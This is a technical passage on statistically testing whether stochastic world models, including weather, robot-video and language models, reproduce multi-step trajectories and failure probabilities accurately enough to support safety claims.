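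Distances between paths are still useful when they are small. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) proposes estimating the distribution of distances between the trajectories of two systems, and shows that systems with small distances satisfy nearly the same specifications. Suppose the tank and its model stay within half a degree of each other for a whole run with probability 0.95, and the model stays below 27.5 degrees with probability 0.99. The real tank can reach 28 degrees only if one of these conditions fails, so it stays below 28 with probability at least 0.94. If the two runs have large, separate random shocks, the distances are large even for a perfect model, and the argument gives no useful bound.

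### Checks at one lead time

Suppose the tester has $N$ held-out runs and simulates $M$ rollouts from the start of each. The simplest comparisons use a single lead time $h$.

*Coverage* is the fraction of the $y_i$ that fall inside their predicted intervals. It showed that the quadruped model's spread was too narrow. With 100 independent runs, chance alone shifts the coverage of a correct 90% interval by about 3 percentage points either way.

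A *rank histogram* checks all levels together. The tester sorts the $M$ rollouts by their value at lead time $h$ and notes where the recorded value falls among them. If the recording is another draw from the same distribution, each of the $M+1$ positions is equally likely, so the histogram is flat. As in a histogram of $z$ values, a U shape suggests too little spread, a dome suggests too much, and a slope suggests bias. The usual test for flatness assumes independent ranks, but *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) warns that ranks from successive forecasts generally aren't independent.

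The *spread-to-error ratio* compares the typical disagreement among rollouts with the typical error of their mean. Let $S^2$ be the average variance among the $M$ rollouts from one start, and let MSE be the mean squared error of their average. For a correct model, the expected MSE is $(M+1)/M$ times the expected $S^2$, where the extra $1/M$ comes from averaging a limited number of rollouts. The ratio

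$$\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{S^2}{\text{MSE}}}$$

should therefore be close to 1. A value below 1 usually leads people to conclude that the model is overconfident.

Weather centres rely heavily on these last two checks, but a bad model can pass both. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, show that for large samples

$$\frac{M+1}{M}S^2 - \text{MSE} \;\approx\; -b^2 + \Delta V - 2\,\Delta C .$$

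Here $b$ is the average bias. $\Delta V$ is the variance of the forecast values over all starts minus the variance of the real values. $\Delta C$ is the covariance between two rollouts from the same start minus the covariance between a rollout and reality. All three are zero for a correct model, but they can cancel each other in an incorrect one.

In one of Dirkson and Buehner's simulated examples, the real values have variance 1 and the forecasts have variance 4. The spread matches the error and the rank histogram is flat, but when the rollouts average 3, the real value is typically about 1.6. The model also gives an average probability of 21% to values above the real 95th percentile, which occur 5% of the time. In another example, the forecasts vary too little (variance 0.6), and the model gives such values an average probability of only 1.7%. Both models pass both checks because large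 errors in some situations offset small errors in others. As with one-step tests, the remedy is to test different situations separately, for example by grouping the runs by the average of their rollouts.

The problem also occurs in Canada's operational weather ensemble. Dirkson and Buehner found that its five-day temperature forecasts for a large region of the southeastern United States had almost exactly the right spread for their error, once they removed the average bias. But the forecasts varied too much from day to day and overstated the chance of unusually high temperatures.

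A misleading ratio can also lead to a harmful correction. In a third simulated example, every forecast departs from the long-run average by twice as much as it should. $S^2$ is 0.4 and the squared error is 1, so the model looks overconfident. Adding noise to the rollouts flattens the histogram but leaves the squared error at 1. Halving every departure reduces both $S^2$ and the squared error to 0.1. Dirkson and Buehner recommend directly measuring the bias, the difference in variance, and whether rollouts correlate with one another as strongly as they do with reality.

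### Why calibration at every lead time is not enough

A model can pass every possible check on each lead time separately and still be wrong about whole runs. Suppose a run has 100 steps, the reading at each step has a standard normal distribution, and the limit is 2.33, which a reading exceeds 1% of the time. In the real system, each run has a single randomly drawn reading that stays the same throughout, while the model draws a new one at every step.

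| Quantity | Real runs | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being over the limit at a given step | 1% | 1% |
| Standard deviation at a given step | 1 | 1 |
| Average number of steps over the limit | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of exceeding the limit at least once | 1% | 63% |
| Median of the highest reading in a run | 0 | 2.5 |

The 63% is $1-0.99^{100}$. Here the model overestimates the risk. Conversely, if the real system drew a new value at each step and the model kept one value for the whole run, the model would give a probability of 1% to a breach that happens in 63% of runs.

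A tester can use *shuffling* to find out whether a check can detect errors in how steps are connected. The tester takes the rollouts from one start and randomly swaps values between them, separately at each step. This keeps the same set of values at each step, so coverage, ranks and spread don't change, but it removes any connection between one step and the next. A check that gives the same result before and after shuffling provides no evidence about how the steps are connected.

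*EnScale* (2025) compares methods that turn coarse climate simulations into detailed local ones. A rival method, CorrDiff-s, performed best on calibration, spatial structure and extremes, but not on structure over time. Among the stochastic methods, EnScale-t performed best on correlations over time, and it was the only one that models them explicitly.

### Scores for a whole run

One way to include the connections is to treat the whole run as a single long vector and score the forecast of that vector. The *energy score* is

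$$\text{ES} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - y\rVert - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - X'\rVert ,$$

where $y$ is the recorded run, $X$ and $X'$ are two independent rollouts, and the bars mean ordinary distance. Lower is better. The first term penalises rollouts that are far from the recording, and the second gives credit for spread, so a model can't do well simply by predicting the average path. For a single reading, the formula gives the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which forecasters use widely. The energy score is *strictly* proper, as *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) notes, so only the true distribution attains the best expected value.

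In practice, the energy score responds weakly to errors in how readings depend on one another. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) cites several earlier studies that report this weakness. In the example in the table, the correct model has an expected score of 5.6 and the wrong one 6.5, a difference of 15%, although the wrong model's breach probability is 63 times too high. Most real errors are far less extreme than this one.

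The energy score can respond weakly to other kinds of miscalibration too. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) tests a weather model that forecasts five variables together. It measures each error relative to the predicted variances and correlations. The square of this measure should average 5, one for each variable. For one-hour forecasts, the average was 4.22, and correcting the width of the forecasts raised it to 4.97. The correction improved the energy score by only 0.2%, from 0.2747 to 0.2741.

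The *variogram score* focuses on differences between pairs of readings:

$$\text{VS} = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p - \mathbb{E}\,|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2 .$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ let the tester emphasise certain pairs, such as neighbouring steps, and $p$ is often 0.5. In the table's example, readings within a real run never differ, so the correct model scores 0 on every pair. The wrong model scores about 0.96. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) compared four scores on financial data and found that the energy score was generally the worst at telling models apart. The variogram score with $p=0.5$ made the fewest mistakes in identifying the true model. With $p=2$ it sometimes separated models more sharply but was often wrong.

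The variogram score can't detect a constant bias. If a model's temperatures are five degrees too high at every step, the differences between steps are still right, so the score doesn't change. The score also can't detect dependence that involves three readings at once, as in the machine whose third step depends on whether the first two matched. A tester should therefore use it together with the checks at each lead time.

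### Testing whether the two sets of runs differ

A more general approach is to train a classifier to tell recorded runs from simulated ones, then measure its accuracy on runs it wasn't trained on. If half the runs are real, the best possible classifier has an expected accuracy of 1/2 plus half the total variation distance between the two distributions. An accuracy of 60% on a large test set therefore implies a distance of about 0.2 or more.

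A classifier's failure to tell simulated trajectories from recorded ones is much weaker evidence about the model than its success would be. The classifier may be poor, or the test set too small. With 100 test runs, chance alone moves the accuracy by about 5 points either way. Even the best possible classifier may barely beat chance when the model badly understates the risk of failure.

*Kernel tests* need no classifier. They use a function $k$ that measures the similarity of two runs and compute

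$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y),$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are rollouts and $Y$ and $Y'$ are recorded runs. The result, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*, is zero if runs resemble members of the other set as much as members of their own. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. To judge whether a value is surprisingly large, the tester can pool the runs, split them at random many times, and recompute it for each split.

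The *signature kernel* is a common choice for comparing whole paths. The signature of a path is an infinite list of numbers arranged in levels. The first level records how far the path moved overall, and later levels record finer detail. *Signature-based validation of real-world economic scenarios* (2022) uses this kernel to check simulated economic scenarios against data.

A test that can detect any difference in theory may miss a large one in practice. Alden, Horvath and Issa (2025), in *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests*, simulated two sets of 128 random walks, one with volatility 0.2 and the other with 0.3. At the 5% significance level, the test missed the difference in 73% or 86% of trials, depending on the version of the formula. This happened because the first level of the signature, which has the greatest weight, reflects only average movement, and that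 was the same for both kinds of walk. Later levels have less weight because the size of the $m$th level shrinks roughly as $1/m!$. Multiplying all the paths by 3 gave the later levels more weight, and the test then missed the difference in 2% or 7% of trials.

The right setting depends on which difference the tester wants to detect. When two processes differed mainly in skewness, the test missed the difference in 95% of trials, and rescaling didn't help. A more elaborate transformation of the paths reduced the miss rate to 21%. Alden and colleagues recommend choosing the settings on one part of the data and running the test on another.

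A simpler test can do better when the tester knows which difference to look for. Again with 128 walks on each side, comparing the variances of the final values would miss the difference between 0.2 and 0.3 less than 1% of the time.

### Choosing statistics from the safety claim

A safety claim usually indicates which features of a run matter. For a limit $L$, three useful ones are the highest reading, the first time over the limit, and the time spent there:

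$$\max_{k\le n} x_k, \qquad \min\{k : x_k > L\}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{x_k > L\}.$$

For each held-out run, the tester simulates, say, 99 rollouts from the run's starting state and computes the statistic for each. The recorded value is ranked among the simulated ones, from 1 to 100. If the model is right, all ranks are equally likely. Ties are broken at random, and a run that never crosses the limit counts as crossing later than any that does. Each held-out run gives one rank, so if the runs are independent, the ranks are too, and the ordinary tests for uniformity apply.

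In the table's example, half the real runs never rise above 0, but rollouts of the wrong model almost never stay that low. Ten held-out runs would be enough to expose the error. The test uses the rank of every run, including those that come nowhere near the limit, so it is informative even if the log contains no breach. It is much less informative about the extreme tail, and a claim about a failure rate of one in 1,000 runs needs far more data.

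The average time over the limit would be a bad choice because it equals the sum of the exceedance probabilities at each step, so shuffling doesn't change it. In the example, the average is 1 step for both the system and the model, but the full distributions are very different, with 99% of real runs and 37% of rollouts spending no time over the limit.

Comparing simulated trajectories with recorded ones checks only the statistics the tester chose. A model may get the highest temperature reading right and still be wrong about streaks of hot readings. The tester should choose the statistics before looking at the results, because a correct model will fail, on average, one of every 20 independent tests at the 5% level.

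### A weather model with the right spread

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a world model of the global weather. FGN advances six hours at a time for 15 days, so each rollout has 60 steps. It has four separately trained networks, and each rollout uses one of them throughout. Alet and colleagues chose the design using data from 2022, trained the final model on data up to the end of that year, and tested it on 2023 with 56 rollouts from each starting state.

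FGN's spread-to-error ratio was close to 1 at all lead times for the plotted variables. FGN also had a lower CRPS than GenCast for 99.9% of combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, by 6.5% on average.

The training used the CRPS of one variable at one place at a time, which doesn't require the places to fit together. Separate models for each location could do well on it and still produce impossible weather maps. Alet and colleagues therefore tested the joint structure in several ways:

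- They took the average or the maximum over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across and scored that. FGN's score was better than GenCast's by 8.7% for averages and 7.5% for maxima.
- They scored quantities that depend on two predicted variables. FGN was 4.8% better for wind speed, which combines the east–west and north–south components, and 7.8% better for a pressure-related difference between two altitudes.
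- They compared how much the maps vary at each spatial scale with real weather. The match was generally good, though some fields had small artefacts.
- They followed tropical cyclones. From 3 to 5.5 days ahead, FGN's average track was about as accurate as GenCast's a day earlier in the forecast.

These tests are strong evidence about the weather map at a given moment, but weaker evidence about how the weather at different moments is related, because each score applies to one lead time. Even the cyclone tests assess only a cyclone's position at a given time or the chance that one will be in a given place then. A claim about, for example, seven consecutive days above 35 degrees would need a test that scores that event. A year also provides few independent examples of anything that lasts for days, because it has 1,460 six-hourly starting times but only 24 separate 15-day periods.

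Average scores can also be good when a few rollouts are very bad. During validation, Alet and colleagues noticed from plots of variation by spatial scale that one of their trained networks produced a number of unstable rollouts, so they discarded it and trained a replacement. A version of their model trained only on single steps outperformed GenCast on most measures but occasionally produced physically impossible weather late in the forecast. They found these cases by looking at the worst forecasts individually, which is a sensible addition to average scores. They didn't see the problem after fine-tuning on rollouts of up to eight steps.

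### Language models that drift

A language model is also a world model in the sense used here, with the text so far as its state and the next *token* (a word or part of one) as its next step. There is a simple check on its rollouts. Let $w_t$ be the tokens of real text and $\hat w_t$ those that the model generates, and compare

$$L_t = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \hat p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\big], \qquad H_t = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \hat p(\hat w_t \mid \hat w_{<t})\big].$$

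$L_t$ is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to real text at step $t$, and $H_t$, the model's *entropy*, is the same average for text it generates itself. For a perfect model, the two are equal at every step. If $H_t$ rises above $L_t$ as the text gets longer, the rollouts are becoming less like real text.

Braverman and colleagues found this drift in four models, including GPT-2, whose uncertainty more than doubled on its own text. In one of the others, uncertainty rose only from the equivalent of a choice among 28.1 equally likely words to one among 34.7.

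In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) asked whether larger models drift less. They tested 19 models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems, each from a prompt that included 128 tokens of the original. For each kind of text, the researchers used 5,000 examples of up to 1,024 tokens and measured the gap between average entropy and average loss.

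Loss on real text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while entropy kept rising. The gap followed a power law in model size, and the table gives the approximate exponents. An exponent of 0 means size makes no difference, and a more negative one means the gap shrinks faster as models grow.

| Text | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.0 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
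| Stories | 0.0 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Code | −0.2 | −0.35 | −0.33 |

Halving the gap requires a model about 200 times larger if the exponent is −0.13, and about seven times larger if it is −0.35. All four families came out before 2025, so newer models may have different exponents.

The predictions come from a simple theory of how rollouts go wrong. Suppose a rollout goes wrong whenever the model generates a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the $i$th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of generating such a token shrinks as $m^{1/\alpha-1}$, where $m$ is the amount of training data. In ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the chance hardly falls, because more data keeps adding new rare words. In code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, so rare tokens matter less as the data grows. Cao and colleagues caution that three data sets are too few to establish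 the connection firmly.

People still get long, coherent texts from these models because the ones they use are usually *instruction-tuned*, meaning trained further to follow requests. Cao and colleagues found that this tuning lowers entropy but raises the loss on real text. In the largest models it overshot, leaving entropy below the loss. Sampling at a lower *temperature*, which makes likely tokens even likelier, involves the same tradeoff. The text stops drifting, but the model gives too little probability to some of what people actually write.

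Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor choice for a safety claim because it can understate the risk. Using a sampling temperature of 0.8 in the tank's model would multiply the variance of its noise by 0.8. The predicted risk of exceeding 28 degrees on a heating step would fall from about 0.001 to less than 0.0003, even though the real tank had not changed.

The trade-off is avoidable in principle. Cao and colleagues prove that a model can adjust each token's probability according to how much entropy would follow it, and so remove the gap without raising the loss. Their method is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step.

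Checking that a model's rollout entropy matches its loss on real data is also a weak test on its own. For the model that always assigns a 10% chance to the machine being hot, both are 0.325 per step. The model passes at every step of a run of any length, even though it misses a failure that is almost certain.

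## Testing predicted probabilities of failure

Scores for full trajectories depend on many features of a run, most of which have nothing to do with safety. A more direct check is to compare the model's predicted probability of failure with how often real runs fail.

### Comparing predicted and observed failures

For each held-out run $i$, the tester simulates many rollouts from the recorded starting state under the same policy. The fraction that fail is the predicted probability $\hat p_i$. If the model is right and the runs are independent, the number of real failures has

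$$\text{mean } \sum_i \hat p_i \quad\text{and variance } \sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i).$$

Suppose there are 200 runs and the average predicted probability of failure is 6%. The expected number of failures is 12, with a standard deviation of at most 3.4. If 21 runs fail, that is at least 2.7 standard deviations too many, so the model probably underestimates the risk. The predictions can differ from run to run, so the tester can pool runs from many starting states and policies.

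As in one-step tests, errors can cancel when runs are pooled, so the tester should repeat the comparison for each policy, each kind of starting state and each range of predicted probabilities. A *reliability diagram* plots observed frequency against predicted probability. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of runs in each range.

Grouping starting states by predicted probability can make a correct model look bad if the tester simulates too few rollouts. Suppose every starting state has a 10% risk of failure and the model is exactly right, but the tester simulates only 20 rollouts from each state. About 12% of the states will have no failed rollouts and get a prediction of zero, although a tenth of the real runs from them fail. Another 13% will get a prediction of 20% or more, but only a tenth of their real runs fail. The model looks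 overconfident because the tester's estimates are noisy. With 2,000 rollouts per state, nearly all the predictions would be between 8.7% and 11.3%.

### Ranking policies and predicting their failure rates

Much of the recent evidence comes from robotics. Testing a robot policy on hardware is slow, so researchers run the policy in a world model that generates video of what the robot's cameras would see. They then check whether policies succeed as often in the generated video as on real robots.

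Many papers report a correlation between predicted and actual failure rates. Spearman correlation depends only on whether the model ranks the policies correctly. Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, which need not be the line where predicted and actual rates are equal. Suppose three policies fail in 1%, 2% and 4% of runs, and a model predicts 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.04%. Both correlations equal 1, even though the model understates every risk by a factor of 100. A correct ranking is enough for choosing the best policy, but not for judging whether that policy is safe enough to use.

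Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, provide a good example, with real outcomes from robot hardware. They ran three policies on four tasks, for a total of 200 runs, and then ran the same policies in their world model from the recorded starting images. Over the 12 combinations of policy and task, an early version of the model had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with real success. But the line that best fitted the results, in percentages, was

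$$\text{predicted success} = 0.76 \times \text{real success} + 18.4 .$$

According to this line, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed 26% of the time. The model tended to turn missed grasps into successful lifts, probably because its training data contained few failures. Wang and colleagues then made simulated failures 10% of the data in the last stage of training. The correlation rose only to 0.95, but the line changed to $0.82 \times \text{real} + 10.5$, which gives a success rate of about 19% for the same policy.

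The improvement doesn't extend to good policies. For a policy that actually fails 10% of the time, the first line predicts a failure rate of 13% and the second predicts 16%. Neither line is precise, because each combination had only about 17 real runs, few enough that chance alone typically moves a success rate near 50% by about 12 points.

Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, replay recorded actions in a world model and report a correlation of 0.870 between the predicted reward and success on robot hardware. That reward could rank policies well without being a probability.

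Other measures combine correct outcomes with realistic video. The main measure in *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is also a correlation with results on real robots, but the paper also had people score rollouts from 0 to 3. A rollout with the right outcome gets 3 if the video is realistic and 2 if it is flawed. A rollout with the wrong outcome gets 1 or 0. A model that produces realistic video but is right only half the time therefore averages 2, the same as a model with flawed video that is always right, although the second model is far better for a safety claim. Ma and colleagues found that following the robot's actions faithfully over long rollouts mattered more for judging policies than short-term realism.

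### How far off the predicted rates are

In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare the success rates predicted by their world model with those in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator of a robot arm that stands in for the real world. They ran eight policies, with success rates from 29% to 85%, from the same 300 starting states in both. The average gap was 2.8 percentage points and the largest was 7.0. With 300 independent runs on each side, even a perfect model would typically be about 3 points off by chance, so the average gap is about as small as this test could be expected to show.

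They also tested a general video generator fine-tuned on LIBERO recordings. Its average gap was 8.3 points, and its predictions were too low for the best policies. The top three succeeded in 79%, 82% and 85% of simulator runs, but the predicted rates were about 67%, 69% and 67%, with the best policy's the lowest by a small margin. The Pearson correlation was still 0.91.

Training a policy inside a world model makes the test harder, because the policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Davies and colleagues trained one policy for 200 steps inside PrimeSim. Its success rate in the simulator rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, while PrimeSim's own estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%. PrimeSim still did not overestimate the success rate, although longer training would give the policy more chance to exploit the model's mistakes.

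Human or automated judges of the rollouts can also introduce errors. PrimeSim applies a classifier to every frame and counts a rollout as a success if the classifier labels any frame a success. If such a classifier wrongly labeled 0.1% of frames as successes, independently from frame to frame, it would count 18% of failed 200-frame rollouts as successes.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also took the real outcomes from a conventional simulator, RoboTwin. They ran four policies on three tasks at two levels of visual difficulty, ten times per combination. They then replayed the recorded actions in the world model, so the policies never responded to generated images. People who didn't know which model had made each video judged whether the robot had succeeded. The mean error in the success rate was 7.1 points, compared with 12.9 for Ctrl-World, a rival world model.

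Over all 240 runs, DreamTrue predicted 97 successes, compared with 96 in the simulator. But it showed 12 of the 144 failures as successes and 11 of the 96 successes as failures. These errors nearly cancelled in the total because successes and failures were both common. If the same error rates applied to a policy that fails in 1% of runs, the model's predicted failure rate would be about 12%, and almost all the predicted failures would be false alarms. Good results on policies that often fail are therefore weak evidence that the model will be accurate for the reliable policies that safety claims usually concern.

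Test conditions matter as much as the policies. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran one fixed policy in the LIBERO simulator from two sets of 25 starting states. In the first set, a bowl was in a familiar position. In the second, they had moved it outside the range of positions in the world model's training data. They did this for two tasks, and tested the world model before and after extra training that compared its generated sequences with recorded ones.

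| Task and bowl position | Success in simulator | Predicted before extra training | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, familiar | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Task 1, moved | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| Task 2, familiar | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| Task 2, moved | 68% | 88% | 76% |

In task 1, the original model looked adequate until the bowl was moved. It then predicted a success rate of more than a third for a policy that always failed. In task 2, the original model predicted that moving the bowl would lower the success rate by 12 points, close to the 16-point fall in the simulator. But it put the risk of failure at 12% when the actual risk was 32%. Predicting the effect of a change accurately is not enough if the safety claim depends on the final probability.

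### Predicting safety directly

When only the probability of failure is needed, a neural network can predict it directly, without simulating the run, after training on past runs that people or sensors have labelled safe or unsafe. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) compares the two approaches on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a physical miniature car called a Donkey Car. In all three, the controller receives only camera images.

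Each predictor takes recent images and estimates whether the system will be safe a given number of frames later. A *monolithic* predictor estimates this directly from the images. A *composite* predictor first forecasts future images, or a compressed version of them, and a second network classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe. The table compares a simple monolithic network with the composite design that did best on the racing car. The F1 score combines the share of "safe" predictions that were correct with the share of safe cases the predictor found, and a perfect score is 100.

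| System and frames ahead | F1, monolithic | F1, composite | Unsafe cases called safe, monolithic | Unsafe cases called safe, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 60 | 88.0 | 94.6 | 27% | 18% |
| Racing car, 120 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 39% | 27% |
| Racing car, 180 | 73.8 | 79.0 | 54% | 36% |
| Donkey Car, 30 | 89.0 | 88.2 | 26% | 32% |
| Donkey Car, 60 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 37% | 35% |
| Donkey Car, 90 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 43% | 42% |

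Mao and colleagues conclude that forecasting first works better over long horizons. Their results for the simulated racing car support this, but the two designs performed about equally well on the physical car. The choice of forecaster also mattered a great deal, and another composite design scored only 61.5 on the racing car at 180 frames.

One weakness of composite predictors is that the judging network is trained on real images but applied to forecasts. On normal racing-car images, it misclassified 0.4% of unsafe cases as safe. This rate rose to 53% on 500 forecasts that differed strongly from the training images. Adjusting the network to give consistent answers for altered copies of the same image reduced it to 7%.

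Probabilities were easier to get right than yes-or-no answers. Mao and colleagues corrected the raw outputs using separate data. On the racing car, the best method was *isotonic regression*, which replaces each output with the frequency observed among similar outputs while keeping their order. At 180 frames, this kind of correction reduced the expected calibration error from 0.139 to 0.009 for the monolithic network and from 0.052 to 0.0002 for the composite predictor. It worked less well on the physical car, where the error at 90 frames fell from 0.28 to 0.07 for the monolithic network and from 0.22 to 0.15 for the composite predictor.

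The raw outputs may have needed so much correction partly because the researchers balanced the training data so that half the examples were unsafe. If only 5% of cases are really unsafe, a network trained this way will predict a 50% risk when the images contain no useful information, although the correct prediction is 5%.

They also calculated error margins intended to hold 95% of the time for the average prediction in a group of similar cases. The margins held about as often as intended, and averaged 0.09 for the racing car and 0.06 for the Donkey Car. Margins of this size may be narrow enough for warning a driver, but 0.09 is too wide to show that a risk is below 1%.

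The safety label in these experiments also describes a single moment, so a car that leaves the track and returns by frame 180 counts as safe. A predictor for a whole run would need labels that record whether the car ever left the track. It would also need new data whenever the policy or the safety requirement changed, whereas a world model can simulate the new case if its predictions remain accurate there.

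### How many runs a rare failure needs

In all these experiments, failures were common. Testing becomes much harder when they are rare. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $N$ independent runs is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If a system completes 300 runs without a failure, its failure rate is shown to be below about 1%. One failure raises the bound to $4.7/N$ for $N$ runs, so the tester then needs about 470 runs to support the same claim. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% is safer than the 1% bound requires, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs. If engineers then fix the cause, they have a new system and must start counting runs again from zero.

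A series of runs without failures is also weak evidence that a model's predicted failure rate is right. If the model predicts a rate of 0.1% and 300 runs all succeed, the true rate could still be a tenth of the prediction or nearly ten times as high.

A tester needs about 800 runs to tell a failure rate of 1% from a rate of 2%. The expected number of failures is 8 at the lower rate and 16 at the higher. A tester who rejects the 1% figure after 13 or more failures will reject it about 6% of the time when it is correct, and about 81% of the time when the true rate is 2%. The number of runs needed to tell a rate from its double is inversely proportional to the rate.

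| Failure rate | Runs without failure needed to show the rate is lower | Runs needed to tell it from twice the rate | Time for the runs without failure, at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 800 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 8 million | nearly 6 years |

For most systems, a claim of one failure in a million runs is impossible to test this way. The conditions would also have to stay the same for all those years. Evidence for such a claim has to come from a model or from events more common than the failure itself, and either source adds an assumption.

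### Importance splitting

Even in a world model, ordinary sampling is too slow for very rare failures. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 10% takes 100 million rollouts. PrimeSim generates about 10 frames per second on one graphics processor, so at 240 frames per rollout they would take about 75 years.

*Importance splitting* breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Physicists developed the method around 1950 to estimate how many particles get through thick shielding. It needs a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure, such as how near a car is to the edge of the road, and a series of increasing thresholds for that score, the last of which marks failure.

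1. Simulate many rollouts from the start, and record the fraction that reach the first level before the run ends.
2. Save the state of each of those rollouts at the moment it reaches the level.
3. Start a new set of rollouts from randomly chosen saved states, and record the fraction that reach the next level in the time remaining.
4. Repeat until the last level, and multiply the fractions together.

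If there are six levels and a tenth of the rollouts reach each one, the estimate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. With 1,000 rollouts per level, its standard error is about 23% if the rollouts are independent. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million rollouts for the same accuracy. In practice, the error is larger because rollouts that restart from the same saved state resemble one another.

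The saved state must contain everything the model carries forward, including the step number and any counters. If each rollout uses one member of an ensemble, the restarted rollouts must keep that member. The rollouts that pass the first levels will then come disproportionately from the members that predict the most danger, so the ensemble needs enough members that the result doesn't depend on one or two.

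Splitting helps only if failures develop gradually. The tank exceeds 28 degrees because of a single large noise draw on a heating step. A reading of 27 degrees doesn't make the next one more likely to exceed 28, because the thermostat switches the heater off. *Importance sampling* works better here. The simulation draws the noise from a different distribution that makes failure common, and multiplies each result by the ratio of the original density to the new one. If the simulation draws temperatures around 28 when the tank heats from 15 degrees, 1,000 draws estimate the probability of exceeding the limit with a standard error of 6% of its value. With ordinary draws, the standard error would be larger than the probability.

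These methods precisely estimate the *model's* probability of failure. Treating that estimate as the true risk also assumes that the model is accurate near failure, where there is usually the least data. If the tank's real noise has a standard deviation of 0.62 degrees instead of 0.60, the true risk on this heating step is about 40% higher than the estimate, and simulating more draws from the model won't correct the error.

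Engineers can also split a test on real equipment by starting the equipment in states close to failure and recording how often it gets worse. They have to assume that a state they prepared behaves like one that arises in normal operation. This may be wrong if, for example, they place a car at the edge of the track, because it isn't already skidding as a car that got there while driving might be. The engineers also need to know how often each near-failure state occurs in normal runs.

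### Near misses

A log with no failures may still contain many near misses, and a tester can check whether the model predicts those correctly. For the tank, a reading above 27 degrees could count as a near miss. The model gives this a probability of 6.7% on a heating step from 15 degrees, so a log of 500 such steps should contain about 33 readings above 27 and probably none above 28. Detecting that the real noise is 0.62 rather than 0.60 would take about 9,400 heating steps by counting readings above 27, and about 54,000 by counting readings above 28.

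The added assumption is that the model correctly describes how near misses turn into failures. This may be reasonable for the tank, where the same noise causes both. It would be wrong if a valve started to stick at 27.5 degrees, because the model could then predict every near miss correctly but not the failures that follow.

A tester can also extrapolate from near misses without using the world model. *Extreme value theory* suggests a standard formula for the chance of exceeding a high threshold $u$ by at least $y$:

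$$P(X > u+y) \approx P(X>u)\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how quickly the probability falls, and $\xi$ describes the shape of the tail. When $\xi$ is zero, the expression in brackets with its exponent becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. Suppose one run in 100 exceeds 27 degrees, and $\sigma$ is 0.217 degrees. The probability of exceeding 28 degrees is then one in 10,000 if $\xi = 0$, about four in 10,000 if $\xi = 0.2$, and about three in 100 million if $\xi = -0.2$. This probability depends on the tail's shape beyond the data, which a few dozen near misses aren't enough to determine.

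Some failures have no near misses. If the tank's heater relay sticks in the "on" position, the temperature can pass 28 degrees after a long series of normal readings. A tester can cause this fault deliberately, much as Liu and colleagues moved the bowl, and check whether the model predicts what happens next. A few dozen runs may be enough because the fault makes failure likely. To estimate the overall risk, the tester multiplies the probability of each known fault by the probability of failure after it, then adds up the results. This requires separate evidence about how often each fault occurs, and it assumes that the list of faults is complete.

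## Training models for multi-step accuracy

Developers usually train a world model one transition at a time. They give it a recorded state and action, and adjust its parameters $\theta$ to raise the probability of the recorded next state:

$$\max_\theta \sum_t \ln \hat p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,u_t).$$

In *teacher forcing*, the model makes every prediction from a recorded state, even if its previous prediction was wrong. It is therefore never trained to continue from its own errors, which it has to do throughout a rollout.

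By the chain rule, the sum of one-step log-probabilities is the log-probability of the whole recorded run, so a flexible enough model with enough data approaches the true kernel, and its rollouts become accurate too. But real models have limited capacity and data. Two of them can fit the recorded transitions equally well and still behave very differently in states that only rollouts reach, and teacher forcing doesn't select for the better one.

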